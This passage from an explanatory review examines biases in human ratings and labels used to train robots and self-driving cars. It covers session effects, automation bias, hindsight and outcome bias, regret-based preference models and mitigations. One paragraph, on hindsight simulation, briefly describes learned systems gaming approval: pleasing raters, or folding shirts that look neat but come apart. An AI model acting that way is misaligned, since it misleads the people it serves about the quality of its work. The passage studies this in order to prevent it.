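| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 98%, comes from Breakout. Smaller rewards alone don't change which moves are best in that game, so the skew probably left the learner with a signal too weak to learn from. The table also shows that one gentle reduction halfway through gave better scores than undistorted rewards in all four games, and about twice the score in Beam Rider. No human took part in these runs, and the simulated trainer marked programs down based on their best score so far, whereas the experiments measured contrast with the previous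 item. The 98% therefore shows how badly a steep skew can damage one kind of learner, but it doesn't predict the loss for a robot with human raters.

### The hour, the length of the session and the side of the screen

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) looked for such influences in the everyday labelling behind Microsoft's search engine Bing. Trained judges, paid by the hour, used a five-step scale to rate how well web pages answered a query, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

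| Condition | Typical shift |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | from −3.8 points (in the small hours) to +2.7 (in the daytime) |
| Day of the week | from −1.0 to +1.2 points, differing by country |
| Each further hour in a session | +1.1 points |
| Each earlier page from the same website | +0.5 points |
| Each further kind of task that day | −0.3% accuracy on items with known answers |

These shifts are much smaller than the differences between judges, whose personal averages had an interquartile range of 13 points. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the time of day alone can determine which one looks better. A robotics team runs the same risk if its raters score the old software after lunch and the new software late at night.

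The analysis allowed for who was judging, so the dip at night isn't just due to stricter people working late. Its cause is less clear, because judges chose their own hours. Fatigue is more likely to explain the changes within a session. Judges' scores rose gradually and varied less, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as falling effort, since a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it. With task switching, cause and effect are uncertain, because judges may switch because they are already doing badly.

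The first label in a session also acted as an anchor, pulling later ratings towards it. The Atari programs had shown the opposite effect. Judges whose first label was "perfect" used that label 47% more often afterwards, and those who began with "bad" used it 9% more often. The influence faded after about ten labels. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people start from the first item and adjust for the differences they notice. If the differences are hard to see, they adjust too little, while an obvious difference can produce contrast. A project therefore can't assume the direction of the bias and subtract a fixed amount from every score.

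Position can affect people's choices when they compare two things side by side. In one test, 1,000 untrained people chose between two copies of a results page, one on a glaring green background that made it hard to read. Of those who saw the green page on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% of those who saw it on the right. With experienced judges and ordinary pages, the left side had an advantage of only about 2%.

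### Labels that people only have to confirm

Many driving projects now show people a machine's answer and ask whether it is right. For *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), reviewers saw the proposed answer highlighted, together with the model's explanation. For *nuReasoning* (2026), one expert reviewed the machine's labels and a second audited the reviewed labels. *nuReasoning* warns that this reduces systematic errors but can't eliminate them. People who check a machine's answers may show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

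In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the errors with mistyped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those they had to apply a definition to spot. Difficult definitions must account for some of these misses, and because everyone saw suggestions, we can't tell how participants would have done unaided. An annotator checking suggested labels may likewise notice a box that misses the car, yet approve the label "pedestrian" on a scooter rider.

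Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer rejections. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. Annotators who must redraw every box they reject have the same reason to reject fewer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and it did not matter whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. People with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did.

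Beck and colleagues used text tables, and there is less direct evidence on images. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which online workers approved boxes that overlapped the correct box by less than half. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators revised a machine's division of videos into labelled segments. They accepted only 24.2% of the segments unchanged but deleted none. So many edits show that they were paying attention, but they may still have been working within the machine's structure.

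Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared labels for the same objects with and without a class proposed by an earlier annotator rather than a machine. The proposal raised the share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen items and by 6.1 points in one set of street scenes, but the share fell by 1.8 points in another set of street scenes. The effect is evidently stronger for some objects than for others, and a household robot's cups and bowls may be among the worst cases.

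Suggestions can also improve labels. *PEANUT* (2023) found that people labelled audio-visual data more accurately with machine assistance, and suggests that software draws tighter and more consistent boxes than people, especially tired people. In a text-labelling study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), one group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so its members weren't growing more trusting. However, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed anchoring among online workers who labelled ambiguous text, and leaves open whether experts would resist it better.

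Any count of accepted errors depends on who decides what an error is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the labels from the public collection that supplied the images. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of them too ambiguous to judge. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

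The AI was trained on labels from the same collection, so a student could be marked correct for copying one of its recurring mistakes. A driving project runs this risk if it grades annotators against labels that an earlier version of the same detector helped to draw. The regrading is also an imperfect standard, because the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images.

### Designing the session

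The simplest remedy for contrast is to shuffle the recordings separately for each rater and to mix old and new versions of the robot in every session. A given fold then follows a good attempt for some raters and a bad one for others, so the shifts become random error. If all raters shared one shuffled order, the fold would follow the same attempt for everyone. Shuffling is easy, but the team must wait until it has recordings from different weeks, so it doesn't suit a robot that learns from live feedback. It also doesn't prevent the individual errors, since Bing's judges received their pages in random order and their first label still influenced the next ten.

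Reference clips can reveal a drift that shuffling misses. The team picks a few recordings of known quality and inserts one after, say, every tenth item. If their average score falls from 3.4 to 3.1 over three months, the raters have become stricter, because the clips haven't changed. This adds a tenth to the rating time, and detecting a small drift takes many ratings. If scores for the same clip have a standard deviation of 0.8, the team needs about 57 reference ratings early on and another 57 later for a fall of 0.3 to exceed two standard errors. The clips should vary, because raters who recognise one may repeat their earlier score, and an excellent clip could lower the next rating. Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues tested reference clips, so the case for them rests on this reasoning.

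A team can also ask raters to compare two folds instead of scoring each one. If a rater has become stricter by 0.3 points, the difference between the folds stays the same, provided that the drift affects both equally. This is a sound reason to prefer comparisons when raters work over many months, but these contrast and anchoring studies did not test it. A rater must also watch two recordings to give one answer, and that answer doesn't show whether either fold is good enough.

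Comparisons bring in the side of the screen, which we can add to the choice formula as a bonus s for the left-hand option:

P(left preferred) = logistic(β(r(left) − r(right)) + s)

The two results for the green page fit a reward gap of −1.04 (already multiplied by β) and a bonus of 0.29 for the left-hand option. If the two options were equally good, that bonus would give the left-hand one 57% of the votes. If half the raters see each arrangement, the bonus favours each option equally often and very nearly cancels. This adds no work, whereas showing both arrangements to every rater doubles it. When people watch two robot programs one after the other, as RoboArena's evaluators do, the team should swap which program goes first.

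To limit fatigue, Thomas and colleagues recommend capping the number of items per session or per day. They also advise releasing the work for all competing systems at the same time and repeating some items in later batches to reveal any shift between batches. They tested none of these measures. A cap means more sessions, and each new session starts with a new anchor. Ten warm-up items that the team discards would cover the period in which the anchor influenced answers at Bing, but in a session of 100 items they take a tenth of the raters' time.

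Pre-drawn labels need a sample that people label from a blank screen. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, show how to use one. They found that acceptance of a proposed class rises almost in a straight line with the share of people who would have chosen it unprompted. Rounding their upper limit to 1, the relation is:

A = δ + (1 − δ)P

P is the share of annotators who would choose a class unprompted, A is the share who accept it when the screen proposes it, and δ is the share who would accept a class that nobody would have chosen unprompted. If 60% of annotators would call an object a cup unprompted and δ is 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% will agree when the screen proposes "cup". A team that knows δ can recover the 60% using P = (A − δ)/(1 − δ). In four image collections δ ranged from about 0.10 to 0.58, so each project should measure its own.

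With the correction, Schmarje and colleagues removed between 20% and 65% of the bias in those four collections. When Penquitt and colleagues applied the method, the excess for kitchen items fell from 16.8 points to 7.2, but in the first set of street scenes it only fell from 6.1 to 5.5. The formula applies only to the class of an object that somebody has already marked, so it can't restore a cyclist the detector missed.

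Blank labelling can be practical on a small scale. For *CausalDriveBench* (2026), annotators who were new to the scenes answered 365 of its 7,285 driving questions without seeing the released answers, and disagreed with only three of those answers. If a blank label takes three times as long as a check, blank labelling a 5% sample adds 15% to the time needed to check the full set. The sample won't expose mistakes that people also make without seeing an existing answer.

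When bias matters, *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) advises against using any proposals unless they make labelling about three times as fast, because correcting the bias otherwise takes too much effort. *BREPS* (2026) took a middle course, showing annotators an object's outline and removing it before they drew their own box. The annotators knew which object to label but had no line to copy. The researchers did this as a precaution and did not measure its benefit.

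### A checklist for the person who sets the task

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve questions to ask before sending work to online annotators, adapted from a list that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. One is whether annotators might fix on a reference point, such as the first item they see. Others are whether annotators can see other people's answers, whether they might overestimate their own ability, and whether they know at the start how long the task will take. For the laundry robot, one could ask whether raters will favour a fold because they like the shirt.

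The team tried the checklist on a task in which people judged what stance web pages took on debated topics. The checklist led them to suspect anchoring and two other biases, so they ran a pilot with 109 workers. Agreement beyond chance was poor, at 0.21. Workers' first answers also correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which suggests anchoring. In the main round, with 56 workers, agreement rose to 0.79 and the correlation fell to 0.04.

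The checklist may not explain that result, because the team had also dropped the ambiguous pages, hired only workers with strong records, and gone from two topics to nine. Clear-cut pages would have raised agreement even without a checklist. The main round also had about half as many workers, which made anchoring harder to detect, and the statistical evidence that anchoring was absent was modest. Dropping the ambiguous pages was the main change, and a robotics team could seldom do the same, because its robot will meet ambiguous objects whether or not they are in the training data.

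Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 published crowdsourcing studies. They judged that anchoring could have occurred in 22 of them, while only eight discussed any of the possible biases. This shows that the checklist's questions apply to many studies, but not how often the biases changed the data. The checklist doesn't prescribe remedies, and no experiment in the paper compares teams that used it with teams that didn't. Its demonstrated benefit is limited to the pilot, where it prompted the researchers to test for anchoring before they collected the main data.

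## Judging a robot's decision when the outcome is known

A self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van that blocks its view of the road ahead. It pulls out to pass and hits an oncoming car. A rater watches the recording and judges whether pulling out was a reasonable decision. She would probably have given the decision a higher score if the oncoming lane had been empty, even though the self-driving car would have had the same information. Shuffling the clips won't prevent this, because each clip shows the outcome.

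Hindsight bias could make her think the oncoming car was easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias could make her mark the decision down even if she judged the risk correctly. The two often occur together, but they need different remedies. An accurate figure for the risk can correct a rater who overestimates it, but it won't help a rater who already knows the risk and still marks the decision down because of the outcome.

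### The founding experiments

The first experiments on hindsight bias were published in 1975 and later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that reported a different ending as fact.

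Students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The figure for a Gurka victory rose similarly, from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. For example, the caution that British officers had learned from their defeats seemed more relevant to students who read of a British victory than to those who read of a Gurka victory. A rater who has seen the crash may likewise notice a shadow beside the van that she would otherwise have ignored.

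In a second experiment, students who knew the ending had to answer as if they didn't. They still overestimated what they would have known, so telling raters to ignore the crash probably won't be enough.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, stated the risks to control for hindsight. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all read the same 8% risk, so a changed estimate of the risk is unlikely to explain the difference.

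Across seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They saw the two versions of each case some way apart, but many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, yet as a group these seven had also rated the successes higher.

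Another of their experiments used gambles, so that raters could not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. A man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the score even when he took the $200 instead. That choice scored 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won. A simulation of what would have happened if the car had waited could sway people rating the car's decision in the same way.

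### How large and how reliable the effects are

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is fairly small on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and put the effect at a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a Cohen's d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. With a d of 0.39, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

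Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories. A recorded drive is more like a case history, so its raters may show less hindsight bias than the average suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists a successful repeat of the 1975 experiments from 2021, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60, but also failures from 2024 and 2025. These failures are a reason to test for the bias in a particular group of raters instead of assuming it, though they don't outweigh the meta-analyses.

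The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found effects between 0.77 and 1.1. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, although the uncertainty was large (0.21 to 1.08). People who rate robots also usually see only one ending per decision, so these figures are probably a better guide to their bias than those from the 1988 students, who saw both.

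Hindsight bias can affect several questions on a rating form. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, distinguish three effects that can occur separately: misremembering one's own forecast, feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, and believing that one saw it coming. They describe an earlier study in which people reviewed information about a hazardous railway route. Those who had learned of a severe accident there reported having foreseen it to a greater extent than those who had not. A label such as "hazard visible before the crash" depends on this kind of judgement.

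People feel more strongly that an event was bound to happen when they have a good explanation for it. A rater who reads the engineers' account of a crash before labelling it may therefore be more biased than one who only watches the video. A polished replay could also increase the bias, since the review article *Hindsight Bias* warns that new tools for visualising data may do so.

### Evidence from cars, decision aids and robot arms

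*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people on judgements of self-driving cars. The car had to either stay in its lane and brake or swerve, and could hit someone either way. In the first experiment, participants considered staying in lane a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss. In the second, participants judged the car after it had hit another road user. Outcome and hindsight effects distorted judgements of swerving more than judgements of staying in lane.

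This asymmetry could push a learner towards braking. Suppose braking and swerving are equally good decisions in a certain kind of scene, and each ends in a collision 10 times in 100. Raters give both manoeuvres 8 points when there is no collision, but deduct 1 point for a collision after braking and 4 points for one after swerving. Braking then averages 7.9 and swerving 7.6, so a learner that picks the higher score will always brake. These deductions are invented, but the experiment supports a larger deduction for swerving. People may have a sound reason to prefer braking, such as that other drivers can predict it more easily. But that reason applies whether or not there is a collision, so it doesn't explain why a collision lowers the rating for swerving more.

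Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people to find out how a bad outcome leads to blame (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). The experiments used stories about human decision makers. In one story, a man tests a repaired car on a normally deserted highway and speeds through an intersection, where he either meets nobody or hits another car. In the other, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens, and the river either stays low or floods and kills three people.

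People who read the bad ending of the flood story thought a flood had been more likely and considered the farmer more negligent and blameworthy. Kneer and Skoczeń's statistical analysis suggests that the ending affected blame almost entirely through people's estimates of the flood's probability and the negligence they inferred from those estimates. By contrast, about two-thirds of the ending's effect on how much punishment people thought he deserved was direct. On a rating form, the question "how much should the robot lose for this?" therefore invites raters to judge the result, even if the project's aim is to measure how risky the manoeuvre was.

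Knowing the outcome affects some people's moral verdicts less than others'. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer gave 731 people dilemmas such as whether a government should grow genetically modified maize to prevent famine. Some participants knew that harm had followed, some knew that it hadn't, and the rest didn't know the outcome. Knowing the outcome shifted participants' estimates of the risk whatever reasons they gave for their verdict, but it shifted moral verdicts only among those who said they had mainly weighed costs against benefits. This lends some support to written deduction rules like Waymo's, which are based on whether the car broke a rule rather than whether the risk was worth taking. However, the participants chose their own reasons, and a rule that a project imposes might not have the same effect.

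People's trust in automation also depends on results that the automation doesn't control. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an imperfect decision aid. After each of 40 answers, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. When participants first chose correctly and then received wrong advice, their trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one. After correct advice, the final result made no clear difference. Participants chose whether to switch, and they may have been less confident when they switched, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome as cleanly as the heart-operation case.

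Robots that fail and then recover present a similar problem. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, they bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the viewer's confidence into a score from −5 to 5. The table shows how the score changed when the first video stopped at the failure and when it went on to show the robot succeed.

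| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper failed to grasp the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| The arm froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| The arm put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| The arm put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| The arm put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing | – | +1.31 |

Violette and colleagues found no significant difference between the six videos that ended in success, so an earlier failure seems not to have affected viewers' judgments if the robot eventually succeeded. But with only about 30 viewers per video, they could easily have missed a difference. The failed grasp followed by success raised the score by 1.08 points less than plain success did, a gap with a standard error of about 1.0.

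Viewers who forgave the failed grasp weren't clearly mistaken, because they were betting on whether the robot would finish the task. But if a rater labels the whole recording "good", the learner may copy the failed grasp as well as the recovery. The annotators for π0.7 avoided this by marking the stretches that contained mistakes. Even the result can be hard to judge. Of the viewers who saw the arm throw away the thermos and stop, 42% counted it as a success, although the bottle was still on the table.

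### What outcome-based labels do to the learner

Suppose that passing the delivery van gains the car 1 point for the time saved, but causes a crash 2 times in 100. A crash costs 100 points, and waiting behind the van scores 0. The expected value of pulling out is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02

so the car should wait. Instead it pulls out in 100 such scenes and crashes twice. Raters who go by the outcome label 98 episodes "good" and two "bad". If the car could not have told the scenes apart, all 100 decisions were equally bad, so 98 of the labels are wrong as judgements of the decision. A learner trained to imitate the good episodes will pull out.

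Comparisons can also mislead the learner. Suppose raters compare the total reward in two clips, one of the car pulling out and one of it waiting, and their choices follow the logistic formula with β = 1. They prefer pulling out in 73% of the pairs without a crash and almost none of the pairs with one, so in 72% of pairs overall. A learner that gives each manoeuvre a single score will score pulling out about 0.9 points higher than waiting. A crash that lowers the reward by 100 points can make a clip lose only one comparison, so most of that loss is missing from the data.

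The learner could instead assign the crash its own reward. Waiting would then be the better choice only if the learner set the loss from a crash above 49 points. But raters would reject the crash clip more than 99.99% of the time even if the loss were 10 points, so no one could tell from their choices whether the true loss is 10 or 100. A team that knows how large the loss is should enter it directly instead of trying to learn it from comparisons.

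The two crashes then go to reviewers, who know how they ended and mark the hazard as obvious. Yet the other 98 scenes looked the same to the car and are labelled "no hazard". If the learner is fitted to all 100 labels unaltered, it will estimate the probability of a hazard at 2%, which happens to be the crash rate. But if the project includes each crash scene 49 times to make the two labels equally common, the estimate will rise to 50%, and the car may brake in traffic where the risk is slight. A large model could also learn to rely on an irrelevant detail that the two crashes share, such as the colour of the van. Engineers who believe the reviewers' labels will try to improve the car's perception, when the mistake was to accept a 2% risk of a crash to save a little time.

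Outcome-based labels can also penalise good decisions. If pulling out caused a crash only once in 1,000 times, its expected value would be about +0.9. Labelling the decision as bad in the one case that ended in a crash would make the learner more cautious than it should be.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Changing one's judgment of a robot's decision after a crash can be reasonable. Fischhoff noted that someone who has seen several similar wars may be right to raise their estimate of the odds of a Gurka victory after learning of another one. Baron and Hershey similarly noted that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the rater has little other information about what the decision maker knew. A robotics project can often supply that information from logs of what the robot's sensors detected and which options it considered.

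Suppose that before the crash the engineers think the risk of pulling out is either 1% or 5%, and consider the two equally likely. Their best estimate is 3%. A crash is five times as likely if the risk is 5%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is 5% rises from one half to five sixths. Their best estimate becomes

(1/6) × 1% + (5/6) × 5% ≈ 4.3%

The engineers should use 4.3% the next time the car meets a van. A rater who says they should have used 4.3% last time shows hindsight bias, because the evidence that raised the figure did not exist yet and the lower figure was correct at the time.

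Some methods show raters consequences on purpose. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation for training language models, in which whoever gives the feedback sees simulated consequences of an answer before judging it. They proposed it because people often can't foresee the consequences, so a system trained on their immediate approval may learn to please them instead of helping them. A household robot could similarly learn to fold shirts so that they look neat on the table but unfold when someone picks them up. A rater who saw only the folded shirt would reward this, so her label would be better if she also saw someone pick it up.

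If each rater saw only one simulated ending of a risky manoeuvre, their judgments would again depend on luck, since 98 of 100 raters would see the car pass the van safely. Showing every rater the range of endings in realistic proportions would also show them the risk. This depends on an accurate simulator, because one that produces oncoming cars too rarely would make pulling out look safe to everyone.

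### Labelling the result or the decision

A project has to choose whether a label should measure the result or the decision. Result labels work for estimating how often a manoeuvre causes a crash, or for a learner that receives the full −100 for each crash and averages over many episodes. A decision label is better when the learner will imitate the behaviour in a single recording or when engineers want to know whether the software chose badly. The shirt needs a result label for whether the fold holds, while the car needs both kinds of label.

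The same distinction appears in the mathematics of learning from comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, contrast two models of how people choose between clips. The usual model is the logistic formula with β = 1, where a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. The alternative assumes that people compare regret, which measures how far each clip's decisions fell short of the best available ones:

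P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

regret = sum over the steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The best action therefore has zero regret, and every other action has positive regret.

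Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have summed rewards of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the robot in the second clip has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would surely prefer the first clip.

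The choice of formula matters more when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues first give a simpler definition of regret, which compares V\* at the start of the clip with the rewards the robot received plus V\* at the end. This works when actions have certain results, but otherwise it counts luck as skill. If the car can gain or lose nothing more after it passes the van or crashes, the simpler definition gives pulling out a regret of −1 in the 98 lucky episodes, as if it were better than the best decision, and 100 in the two crashes. The corrected definition gives 0 − (−1.02) = 1.02 in all 100 episodes. A rater who judged by it would prefer waiting about 73% of the time, whichever ending she saw.

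Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. We can write their score for a decision as

score = −regret + λ × luck

where luck is the amount by which the result was better or worse than the action's expected value, and λ is the share of it that raters credit to the decision. A rater with λ = 0 ignores luck, while one with λ = 1 judges by the simpler definition. When the car passes the van safely, its luck is 1 − (−1.02) = 2.02. The score is then −1.02 + 2.02λ, which is above zero, the score for waiting, once λ exceeds about 0.5. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that λ is above zero, but they don't measure it for people who rate robots.

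Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier result that regret explained a set of human preferences better than summed reward did. This supports designing learners around decisions, although a better fit doesn't mean that the raters were free of outcome bias. The researchers also examined what happens when raters judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, and so treats an estimate of negative regret as a reward. The best behaviour stays the same if the estimate is exact, but errors can lead the learner to seek or avoid situations that end the task. Knox and colleagues recommend that the robot instead choose the action with the lowest estimated regret at each step. Their tests used small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences, so the results show what follows from the regret model but not how well it describes real raters.

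Raters also often lack the knowledge they need to judge regret. A person who watches the car pull out can't tell from the video whether the risk was 2% or 0.1%, and she may be wrong about what the car's sensors could detect. The project has to give raters as much of this information as it can.

### Hiding the ending and other remedies

The surest way to keep an outcome from affecting a judgement is to withhold it from the rater. In an outcome-blind review, the clip stops at the moment of decision, and the rater sees the planned path but not what followed. Waymo's scheme of scoring possible paths comes close to this, since a path that nobody drove has no outcome to see. Some groups in the experiments by Fischhoff and by Fleischhut and colleagues also judged without knowing the outcome. None of these studies tested whether a robot learns better from such labels, so the case for outcome-blind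 review is that it removes the cause of the bias, which is knowledge of the outcome.

Hiding the outcome from raters can fail in several ways. An editor who knows about the crash may cut the clip just after the oncoming car comes into view, so software should cut it at the moment the self-driving car committed itself, according to the log. Raters should see only what the car's sensors captured, not a view from a camera across the street. And if the project sends only crashes for review, raters will soon guess how every clip ends. Mixing each crash with nine uneventful episodes would prevent this, but it would require ten reviews for every crash.

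A blind rater may still approve of pulling out because she underestimates the risk. Result labels can help estimate that risk, but only if they cover many episodes. In this example, pulling out breaks even at a crash risk of about 1%. If the true risk is 2%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no crashes in 100 episodes, and it takes about 770 episodes before an observed rate of 2% lies two standard errors above the break-even point. Rarer crashes would require far more driving or a trusted simulator.

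When raters can't avoid learning the outcome, the project can try to limit its effect. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to do this in both of their stories. The table gives the effect of the bad ending as Cohen's d, so a smaller number means less bias.

| What readers did or learned | Blame, flood | Punishment, flood | Blame, driving | Punishment, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
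| Made a forecast before the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read both endings, then which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Read an expert's figure for the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Making a forecast first helped least. In the flood story, readers' later estimates of the probability still differed by 0.57 between the two endings, which was not significantly less than the 0.66 without a forecast. In the driving story, the difference in estimated probability was no longer significant, but blame was no less biased. A written forecast is still useful because it is a judgement made without knowing the outcome, so the learner can use it directly. The form should lock the forecast before the ending plays, because people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were.

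Reading both endings worked better. The difference in estimated probability was no longer significant in either story, and the effect on blame in the flood story was about half the 0.94 found in the experiment's own comparison group. Giving readers the expert's figure, a 5% chance of a flood, reduced the difference in estimated probability in that story to 0.10. It did less to reduce the effects on blame and punishment, and more than half of the readers still put the risk above 5%. Baron and Hershey's students were also told the exact risk and were still biased. So stating the risk is a good remedy for hindsight bias but removes only part of outcome bias.

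A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. But *Hindsight Bias* reports that people show less of the bias when they consider other explanations for what happened, which fits the result for reading both endings. The findings may differ because the meta-analysis pooled many different interventions. Still, the positive results in the table come from one research team and two stories, and no one in these experiments was labelling robot data.

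Separate labels for the decision and the result give raters a place to record the crash without changing their opinion of the choice. For the car, the procedure could go like this:

1. Software stops the clip when the car commits itself and shows the planned path, the alternatives and the best available figure for the risk.
2. The rater scores the decision and writes down how likely she thinks a collision is. The form then locks both answers.
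3. The clip continues, and the rater records the result. Sensors can do this for collisions, but a person may be needed to judge whether a shirt is properly folded.
4. The project trains the learner's choices on the decision scores and uses the results to update the risk figure.

None of these studies compared such a form with a single overall score. The form adds some work to each clip. A crash is still worth a separate investigation, since it may expose a hazard that was missing from both the rater's judgement and the risk figure. The investigators who write the incident report will know the outcome, so they need to take similar care when judging blame.

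A project can use matched cases to check whether its raters are judging the decision rather than its outcome. The team uses a simulator to give one clip a good ending and a bad one. If different raters see the two versions, the difference between their average scores measures the combined effect of hindsight and outcome bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the team needs about 100 ratings of each version. For an effect of 0.77, it needs fewer than 30 of each.

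Showing the same rater both versions side by side can help correct the bias. About 80% of the people who read both versions of the flood story gave the two cases probabilities within 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale. However, only 49% gave them the same punishment, so many people evidently think that a worse result deserves a larger penalty. A project that wants raters to score the decision rather than its outcome has to ask for that explicitly, because a rater who deducts points for a crash may believe that the penalty should reflect the result.

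## Collecting corrections and demonstrations from people who misread the situation

People can also mislead a robot by acting sensibly on a false belief. Suppose a householder thinks her kitchen tiles are slippery, so whenever the robot starts to carry glasses across them, she takes its arm and steers it around by the carpet. If the tiles actually grip well, the detour only wastes time. A learner with an accurate model of the floor will then infer from her corrections that she likes the longer route.

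### How a belief turns into a wish

Suppose two paths across a grid lead to a goal worth 10 points. One takes 5 steps and passes a single tile beside a cliff, while the other takes 9 steps and avoids the cliff. Each step subtracts 1 point and a fall subtracts 100. If the ground is firm, the short path scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the long one scores 10 − 9 = 1.

Someone who believes there is a one-in-three chance of slipping on the tile beside the cliff, which is the third step, will value the short path at

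(2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × (−3 − 100) = −31

so she picks the long one. A learner that assumes firm ground, and assumes that she does too, concludes that she values the long route by at least 4 points for its own sake. More generally, if p is the chance of slipping that she believes in and b is any extra value she puts on the long path, she will choose it when

b ≥ 4 − 108p

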